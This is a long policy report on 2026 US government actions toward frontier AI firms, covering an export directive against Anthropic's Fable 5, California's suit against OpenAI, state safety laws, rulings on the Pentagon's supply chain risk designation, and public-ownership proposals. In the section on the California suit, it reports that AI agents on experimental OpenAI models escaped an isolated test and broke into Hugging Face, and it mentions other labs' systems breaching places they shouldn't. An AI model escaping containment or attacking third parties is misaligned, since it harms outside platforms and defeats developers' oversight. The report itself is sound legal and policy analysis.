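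The directive's defenders mostly pointed to Anthropic's conduct. Sacks argued that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety and could end the matter by fixing the product. Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, thought Anthropic should have agreed when officials asked it to look at its safeguards again. He also thought phone calls from Amazon's chief executive were a poor way to manage risks to national security.

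### Supporting a power and opposing its use

Two days before the directive, Amodei had called for "more serious and binding regulation" of AI. Ojha remarked in *The AI Kill Switch* that Amodei then got a version of what he had asked for. Anthropic's statement on 12 June repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the block it had just imposed.

This is consistent, as in Wiblin's example of the fire chief. In his essay, Amodei asked for a power to block models that an outside assessment had found to present "unacceptable risks", and for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June directive offered no such protection, and the government issued it without giving Anthropic any written technical evidence.

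Amodei's position may be convenient as well as consistent. In his favour, he published his conditions before he needed them. But no American law then provided the process he wanted, so his conditions allowed him to oppose any block that officials could have imposed that month. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic also refused to pause Fable 5 over a weakness that it then fixed within three weeks. If the company wanted outsiders to judge such questions, it could have suspended the model for a few days and asked the government's testing centre to examine it. Anthropic disputes Sacks's account, so the evidence on this point is mixed. It will become clearer if a regulator with good evidence and a fair procedure ever blocks one of the company's models.

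The first directive could reasonably be described as an emergency order against one known danger, which the administration's supporters could say differs from a permanent licensing requirement for everybody. That description fits events after 26 June much less well, when officials were choosing which organisations could use two companies' models. The Economist's *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* compared getting permission for a release to tipping in America, since both are called voluntary.

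### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over unreleased models it had been testing. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

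The complaint's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a long-established legal term for conduct that endangers the community, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

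OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better isolation and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesman said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had found. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Other companies' failures are a weak defence if OpenAI was careless, but its complaint about being singled out would be stronger if California ignored equally serious failures elsewhere.

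OpenAI can also argue that nobody told it beforehand how well it had to isolate a test. Bonta says the rule for AI is the same as for a car or a toy, which a company may not test without proper safeguards if it could hurt people. But people have decades of experience with testing cars safely and very little with testing autonomous agents, so a judge would have to decide afterwards what a careful developer should have done. California therefore also has trouble meeting Hayek's demand that people be able to foresee how the state will treat them, though less than Lutnick does, since any developer could foresee that breaking into another company's computers might bring a lawsuit.

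### Fines under state law

Two newer state laws set more specific requirements for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. A developer that breaks these rules or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

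New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws leave most safety choices to the developer. A company must say how it will manage its models' risks, but officials do not tell it which requests to refuse. This protects developers from the kind of demand Hegseth made in February, but a company could also write a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without penalty.

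| Question | Export directive of 12 June | California's suit against OpenAI | A fine under the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the official have the power? | Disputed, because remote use of a model may not be an export | Yes, to sue; a court must decide whether the general laws cover these tests | Yes, once the Act is in force |
| What was the reason? | A reported way past Fable 5's safeguards, which many experts considered minor | An attack that had already happened, and allegedly false assurances about testing | Failure to publish a framework or report an incident |
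| Was there a fair procedure? | No hearing or written technical evidence, and immediate effect | Investigation, subpoena and public complaint, with a chance to reply before any penalty | The attorney general must sue and prove the violation |
| Was the penalty larger than its purpose needed? | Yes, since it covered Mythos 5 and every foreign national | Unknown until a court decides on a remedy | No, but it may be too small to deter |

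A first fine under the RAISE Act would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers. A developer might willingly pay that to avoid delaying a launch or revealing an embarrassing failure.

The June directive's one clear advantage was speed. Bonta sued almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial could take years, whereas Lutnick had Fable 5 offline within hours. That speed would matter if a model were helping a foreign service shut down hospitals. Officials could act just as fast under a fairer emergency power, for example one whose orders expired after a week unless officials proved their case to a judge.

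### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Each proposal would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

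Approval before release would have dealt with Fable 5 in a more orderly way, because officials would have had to raise their concerns before people came to depend on the model. It would not have protected Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not released the models that attacked it. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents escaping, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

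All three bills would also let the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, block models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, about an earlier White House intervention over Mythos, complained that officials had no specific authority and no clear threshold for acting. A statute could easily provide the authority without the threshold. If Congress let Commerce block any model it considered dangerous, the next letter like Lutnick's would be legal, but a developer still couldn't know beforehand what might provoke it.

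## March to December 2026: two courts, two answers

While members of Congress were drafting new powers over AI companies, two courts were deciding whether Hegseth had used existing ones lawfully. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sole authority to hear challenges to section 4713 designations. A federal district court in San Francisco heard Anthropic's claims against the president's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on defence contractors dealing with the company, and the section 3252 designation. In August the San Francisco judge found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, but in September the D.C. Circuit found that they had not.

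### When the law protects a contractor's speech

A government contractor keeps the right to criticise the government. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who had criticised the commissioners. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could sue for retaliation, even if the county could have ended the contract without giving a reason. On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Court ruled for a towing company that an Illinois city had dropped from a list of approved firms after the company's owner refused to contribute to the mayor's campaign.

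Contractors' speech has somewhat less protection than other citizens' speech, because the government has to get its work done. Judges weigh these interests with a test from *Pickering*, a 1968 case about a schoolteacher. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the test as requiring the contractor to show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that the speech was a substantial reason for what officials did. The government can still win if its practical needs outweigh the speech, or if it would have done the same had the contractor kept quiet. This weighing applies only when the government acts as a buyer. If it uses its general power over private parties, its practical needs no longer count, and it has to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

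Officials also may not silence someone by pressing others to stop doing business with them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court held that its notices amounted to censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. Hegseth's post of 27 February, which told every defence contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, looks more like these cases than like a government cancelling its own contract.

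### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global computer industry had left military networks open to attack. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or "otherwise subvert" it.

Section 4713, from 2018, covers similar acts by "any person". According to the National Law Review, its list of acts adds extracting data and ends with "or otherwise manipulate", where section 3252 uses "subvert". A person can manipulate a control panel innocently, but can subvert a system only by working against its owner. Most of the Washington case was about this difference.

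Both laws also require the secretary to rule out milder measures. The judges had almost no earlier cases to guide them. When Hegseth acted, the public knew of only one previous use of either power, according to Lawfare.

### Judge Lin's injunction

Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

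The injunction restored the position as it stood before the posts of 27 February. The department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers by any lawful route. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

Both sides accepted that Lin could reach a final decision from the written record, without a trial, as Parloff noted in his Lawfare coverage of the summer hearing. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though not against every agency it had sued.

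### Speech as the motive

The government argued that nothing a company says in connection with a contract negotiation can be protected speech. Lin rejected this, writing that Anthropic had been discussing the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, which is a matter of public concern whether or not a contract is also involved. She cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking someone's business relationships.

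She relied on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had risen partly because of the company's hostility "through the press". The timing also persuaded her. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the penalties came the day after Amodei publicly refused the department's terms. Hegseth announced the designation on social media before his staff had started the paperwork, which she thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

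The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for two years, while the department praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. She also cited the government's own filings, in which its lawyers had written that the real danger was a secret change to the model, whatever rights the department had under its contract. She concluded that signing alone would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

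This last inference is hard to reconcile with the meeting of 24 February, at which Hegseth offered to drop his threats if Anthropic signed. The offer came two days before Amodei's statement and is the government's best evidence that it was reacting to the refusal, not to the criticism. Lin's answer was that Michael was quietly negotiating by email until 4 March while his superiors prepared a public punishment. This explains the wording of the posts well, but the offer still suggests that the company's refusal was at least part of the reason for the punishment.

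The judge did not think the *Pickering* test applied, because a government that orders private companies to boycott another is doing much more than managing its contracts. The government's lawyer had agreed that the test does not cover actions beyond making or ending contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway, since agencies with no role in defence had to stop using Claude, and contractors had to cut ties that had nothing to do with military work. At the hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

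### The missing notice and the misunderstood technology

The Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests. An official label that damages a reputation triggers this requirement only if it also takes away a legal right. Lin's older example was a Wisconsin law under which officials posted the names of excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them alcohol. Her newer example was *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. The Pentagon had listed a technology company as a "Chinese military company", which made it ineligible for some government contracts. The court held that, except in a real emergency, the Pentagon must notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before listing it.

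Anthropic got none of this. It knew the department disliked its terms, but learned the factual basis for the section 3252 designation only after suing. Lin found no emergency that could excuse the omission. Secrecy was not the obstacle either, since the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

A short exchange of letters might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memorandum was wrong about the technology. He had assumed that Anthropic could disable or alter an installed model during combat, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it could not. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a replacement. The department and its cloud suppliers would then test it, and the department would decide whether to install it.

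Michael repeated the shutdown warning in a court declaration on 17 March, but a week later he wrote only about the danger from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that access to installed models was not its "true concern", and that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that the department could refuse an update, so this danger gave it no reason to rush. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the department could not trust Anthropic, which Lin thought was based mainly on the company's criticism.

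The government's behaviour made that distrust less believable. In April, according to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, which had called Anthropic a threat.

### What Lin set aside and what she allowed

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the law as covering covert acts by hostile parties, but the company had openly asked for contract terms. She thought that if stubbornness in a negotiation could make a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer limit the secretary.

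The department had also broken its own rules. Hegseth wrote that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government did not try to defend the contractor ban and conceded that no statute authorised it.

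Anthropic lost its claim, based on the *Youngstown* steel seizure case, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The company had mentioned a few purchasing statutes only in passing, and Lin thought this was not enough to show that the president had no authority over what agencies buy.

Lin set aside the designation and the contractor ban, permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the president's order, and refused the government's request for a week's delay. The government may still end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from anyone it likes, but not as punishment. Lin found that nine departments and agencies had acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude, because they were carrying out an order meant to punish. Her ruling would still allow an agency to drop Claude next year because another model is cheaper. This may be difficult to police, since an official who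 wants to please the president can claim that price was the reason.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case went badly for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. Their order already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

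The panel's split became visible at the hearing on 19 May. Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson said she could see no evidence of maliciousness, though Michael had tried to provide some (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

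On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined. His reasoning about the statute runs roughly as follows:

1. To "manipulate" a product means to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and the word does not imply a bad motive.
2. To "deny" a function means to decline to allow it.
3. Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it, and it has trained Claude to decline some tasks.
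4. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for two purposes, so it might train a future model to refuse them.
5. There was therefore a risk that Anthropic would manipulate Claude so as to deny the department a function, and that is a supply chain risk.

Under this reading, the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

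Katsas linked the two contract limits to training, writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The contract dispute showed that it was willing, and its control over training made it able. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

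The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users, and the disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Neither is strong evidence about Claude Gov. The one refusal described in the California record, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model. Nobody has shown that Claude Gov refused a military task because of either limit. However, the majority did not need such proof, because the statute lets a secretary act on a risk before anything goes wrong.

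Anthropic argued that the department could have protected itself with a milder step, ending the contract. Katsas replied that ending it for the same security reasons would have been just as stigmatising, and noted that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. Lin had given similar evidence of growth little weight, because by then her injunction was blocking most of the harm. Katsas also accepted that the department could prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude.

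On speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation had harmed the company, but it found "no causal connection" between them. The department had tolerated years of public advocacy and kept trying to do business with Anthropic after the company published articles on AI safety. It acted only when Anthropic rejected a contract term the department considered essential.

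The majority also thought that notice after the fact was enough. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority relied on the need for speed and on the war with Iran, which began as the dispute reached its height. The majority added that Anthropic eventually got to respond, and that its answers had not changed the secretary's findings.

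### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the meaning of the statute and did not address the constitutional claims. She relied mainly on a rule judges often use, that general words at the end of a list take their meaning from the examples before them. For example, few people would apply a park's ban on "cars, lorries and other vehicles" to a pram. In section 4713, the words "or otherwise manipulate" follow sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so Henderson thought they covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation.

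The law's history supported the same conclusion. She read the law as a response to "nefarious actors", such as foreign adversaries, who use deception to get into government systems. She did not think Congress had in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

She also objected to the consequences of what she called the secretary's "sterilized definition". Under it, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction is certain to manipulate its product, rather than merely at risk of doing so. The law would then apply whenever the department finds a restriction unreasonable, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor applies it in good faith. Such a contractor would have to give the secretary what he wants or risk an official finding that it threatens national security.

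The question is fairly close on the statute's wording alone. Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it included "extract data" in the same list without any word for malice. Both choices support Katsas. But Henderson's argument about consequences is very hard to answer. Congress passed the law to deal with threats to the supply chain, and under the majority's reading a secretary can use it to win a dispute over contract terms.

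### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different measures under different statutes, so an official can obey both rulings. Both sides had drawn this distinction before the D.C. Circuit decided. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its opening brief that section 4713 was a different legal authority from section 3252. In September the government argued that the designations were "distinct agency actions" and that Lin's judgment therefore did not help the company, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that section 4713 does not require one.

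| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The section 3252 designation, the contractor ban and agencies' compliance with the president's order | The section 4713 designation |
| Does the statute require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the measure? | Yes | No, its refusal of a contract term did |
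| Should Anthropic have had notice first? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because the department had to act quickly |
| Did the department properly rule out milder measures? | No, the record shows no real consideration of any | Yes, it could reasonably prefer a clean break |
| What happened to the measure? | She set it aside or barred agencies from enforcing it | It remains in force |

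The different wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about intent, but not why they disagreed about speech and notice. Both cases involved the same Constitution, the same officials, the same week and Michael's memorandum.

The two courts could in principle both be right about speech. The department might have removed Claude from its own systems even if Amodei had never given an interview, but it is much harder to believe that Hegseth would then have told every military contractor to boycott the company. The majority's ruling would have been easier to defend if it had made this distinction. Its finding of no causal connection is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that lists hostile press coverage among the reasons the risk increased.

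Lin has the better argument on notice. The department kept using Claude for months after declaring the danger urgent, and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. Giving Anthropic a few days to reply in writing would have done little harm and might have corrected the mistake about remote access. The majority called any failure to give notice harmless because a reply "would not have affected" the decision, according to a passage Anthropic later quoted to the full court. A month earlier, in *Hesai*, the same court had refused to presume that a chance to respond would make no difference.

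Neither court has to follow the other because California belongs to a different federal circuit, and only the Supreme Court could settle the constitutional questions for both. After the September ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It may not enforce Hegseth's wider ban, and civilian agencies may use Claude again. The boundary is not always clear to contractors. The purchasing clause that applies the designation forbids using a listed product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asked whether this covers a personnel or accounting system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Contractors have already received requests to certify that they do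 not use Anthropic's products. Any that respond by dropping Claude everywhere will be voluntarily doing part of what Hegseth's unlawful post demanded.

### Whose models could qualify?

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If training a model to refuse manipulates its design, and a refusal denies the buyer a function, then all of them can do what Katsas described. Anthropic stood out for its willingness to do it, which the court inferred from the company's insistence on two contract terms.

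OpenAI might qualify by the same reasoning, because its agreement with the department prohibits some uses and its safety software can block requests as they arrive. If a later secretary decided the software was unreasonably restrictive, OpenAI could hardly deny that it was willing and able to enforce its limits.

Even a model that anyone can download might fall within the definition, since its developer shaped the design before releasing it. But the department could retrain such a model itself, so it would struggle to show that excluding the product was necessary.

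Commentators have extended the point beyond AI. The National Law Review suggested that a company selling software by subscription could "deny" access by cutting off a customer who doesn't pay, and that any developer who sends out updates can "manipulate" its program. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked about a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. The subscription example fits the majority's definitions, but the logistics example is weaker because the law concerns information technology products, not people.

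The government has answered in both courts that it acted because of what this particular supplier did. In Washington it successfully argued that Anthropic had refused an essential contract term. In California it conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than other models and said the difference was trust. By November it was telling the full D.C. Circuit that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

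This explains why the department has left other developers alone, but it does not show that the law would stop a future secretary from acting against them. A secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority reviewed those findings with great deference and accepted the convenience of a clean break as a reason. The ruling gives developers no guidance on which refusals are safe, except that the department must not find them unreasonable.

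A military is right to care about trust, and Anthropic's short-lived plan in June to secretly weaken Fable 5 for some users gave the department some reason to doubt the company. But the distrust officials had recorded in March was largely about the company's public statements. If officials may treat a supplier as untrustworthy because it criticises them, *Umbehr* gives contractors very little protection.

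The ruling also gives developers a reason to be less open. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, and this became the evidence that it might sabotage them. A developer that signed any contract it was offered and then secretly trained its next model to refuse would be much more dangerous to a military, but a secretary would have far less evidence to cite against it.

### The petition for rehearing

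On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. Anthropic warned that, if the ruling stands, American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

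Most outside support has been for Anthropic. Before the September ruling, 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, employees of OpenAI and Google, the American Civil Liberties Union, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein signed or filed briefs supporting it. The docket for those months lists one brief for the government, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

On 20 October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports their claims that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. The briefs show that Anthropic has support well beyond the technology industry, though neither claim bears much on what "manipulate" means.

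A Trump-aligned think tank filed a brief against rehearing in November. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the brief pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. This argument is awkward for the government's side, because the majority had upheld the designation on the basis that it had nothing to do with the company's public advocacy.

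The government filed its opposition on 18 November, and no decision on the petition had been reported by early December. Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the chances were better than usual because the questions were new, one judge had dissented and a court in California had reached the opposite conclusion. If the D.C. Circuit refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the designation will stay in force unless a court sets it aside or the department withdraws it.

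## June to November 2026: proposals for public ownership, and who would then make the safety choices

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, a senator, a rival developer and several commentators proposed that the public should own some or all of the frontier developers. They disagreed about whether the companies were worth trillions, might soon be worth nothing, or were too dangerous to leave in private hands.

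### From a 5% stake to confiscation

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). The companies would pay in newly issued shares, according to the LPE Project. A company with a million shares, for example, would issue another million to a public fund, leaving its existing owners with half of the company.

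Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, and that Americans should share in the wealth and be able to slow the technology down. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that the fund could start by paying everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. A $7 trillion fund implies companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth about $1.8 trillion at the time, so most of the money would have to come from much larger companies. The bill would force those companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest.

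Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. They would cast its votes and choose its representatives on company boards, according to the American Action Forum. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had said he wanted the government to have enough votes and board seats to influence the companies directly.

OpenAI offered much less. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Under the proposal, other leading developers would give up the same share, and a public fund would hold all the stakes. Altman called this the best way to share the gains from AI.

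He may also have wanted political goodwill. He had first raised the idea in early 2025, but the report appeared days after the government restricted the launch of GPT-5.6. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* interpreted the offer as asking the government to be a partner instead of a regulator. President Trump had already called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing". He later told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

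In August, Schneier on Security published a proposal by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them. The proposal would split each company in two. A research agency, similar to a national laboratory, would develop the models under Congress's supervision. Local or regional public utilities would run the computers and charge regulated prices, as many water and electricity suppliers do. The agencies would take no advertising money and try to make AI useful instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence.

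The same two writers had criticised the senator's plan in June, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They argued that a government with shares in AI companies would want their value to rise, and so would be tempted to weaken regulations and suppress competition. They cited Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has made the government slower to act on climate change without making the companies any greener. They preferred to tax the AI companies and build a publicly run model to compete with them, as Switzerland has done with Apertus. Their August plan partly avoids the problem, because a public agency has no share price to protect.

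The journalist Spencer Ackerman wanted the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He was angry that Anthropic was promoting a draft bill under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. Three days later, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He contrasted this with the large sums France paid when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

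These proposals depend on different forecasts. The August plan would apply only if the companies failed, while the senator's fund would be worth most if they thrived. Ackerman's argument depends on how dangerous AI is, not on share prices. The condition for the August plan was far from being met in November, when investors bought $81 billion of stock in Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest ever, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported.

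### The case against government control

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, rejected all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thought full ownership, partial stakes and profit-sharing deals all assumed that AI was too important to leave to competitive markets. He described markets as a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and customers show which work. Under public ownership, officials would decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer thought the history of government control over communications technology showed that this would damage competition, innovation and free speech. He preferred broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

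The February dispute also gives his argument some support on safety. The Pentagon asked three companies for the same terms. Anthropic refused, OpenAI negotiated its own limits, and xAI accepted. The public could compare their answers, and the Pentagon still had suppliers. If the government had owned all three companies, they would probably have given the same answer.

The objection is weaker against the August plan, which would begin only after the market had rejected the companies. The objection also depends on people being able to learn from failed experiments. They can do that with a bad product, but perhaps not with a model that helps somebody start an epidemic. Thierer's general rules might deal with that danger, but they would also take some decisions away from the market.

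### What the government would have to pay

When the American government takes private property, it normally owes the owner the market value, which for Anthropic has risen quickly. Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), the latest figure available when Senator Sanders introduced his bill. By the close of trading on 4 December, its shares were worth about $1.66 trillion (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026).

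OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest target valuation at $1.25 trillion. The table compares these prices with the $200 billion in research and development spending that Congress oversees, according to the August essay, and treats that figure as an annual budget.

| What the government would own | Price | Years of the research budget |
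|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $1.66 trillion | 8.3 |
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 6.3 |
| Both companies | $2.91 trillion | 14.6 |
| 5% of Anthropic | $83 billion | 0.4 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | 0.3 |

Buying both companies would use up the whole budget, including the money for medicine, space and physics, for more than 14 years. A 5% stake in Anthropic alone would cost nearly three times as much as all the stakes the Trump administration has taken so far. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts those at about $30 billion across 43 deals. OpenAI's offer would avoid the expense because the company would give the shares away.

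Staff options and restricted shares would add to the price of Anthropic. At the initial offering, they accounted for the difference between its valuations of $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion. If they added the same proportion to the December price, it would be nearly $2.3 trillion, less what employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

Congress would also have to choose a date for the valuation, and the choice would matter. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that Anthropic's shares briefly fell to $73.85 on 25 November. At that price the company was worth about $970 billion. Nine days later it was worth almost $700 billion more.

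For its money, the government would get a business that had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter. But Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter and has promised to buy about $895 billion of computing capacity. A government that bought the whole company would normally take on those commitments. If it then made the models openly available, as the August essay suggests, it would give up some of the revenue that justified the price. Waiting for the company to fail would be much cheaper, because a buyer in bankruptcy can often leave unwanted contracts behind.

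### Which proposals need Congress

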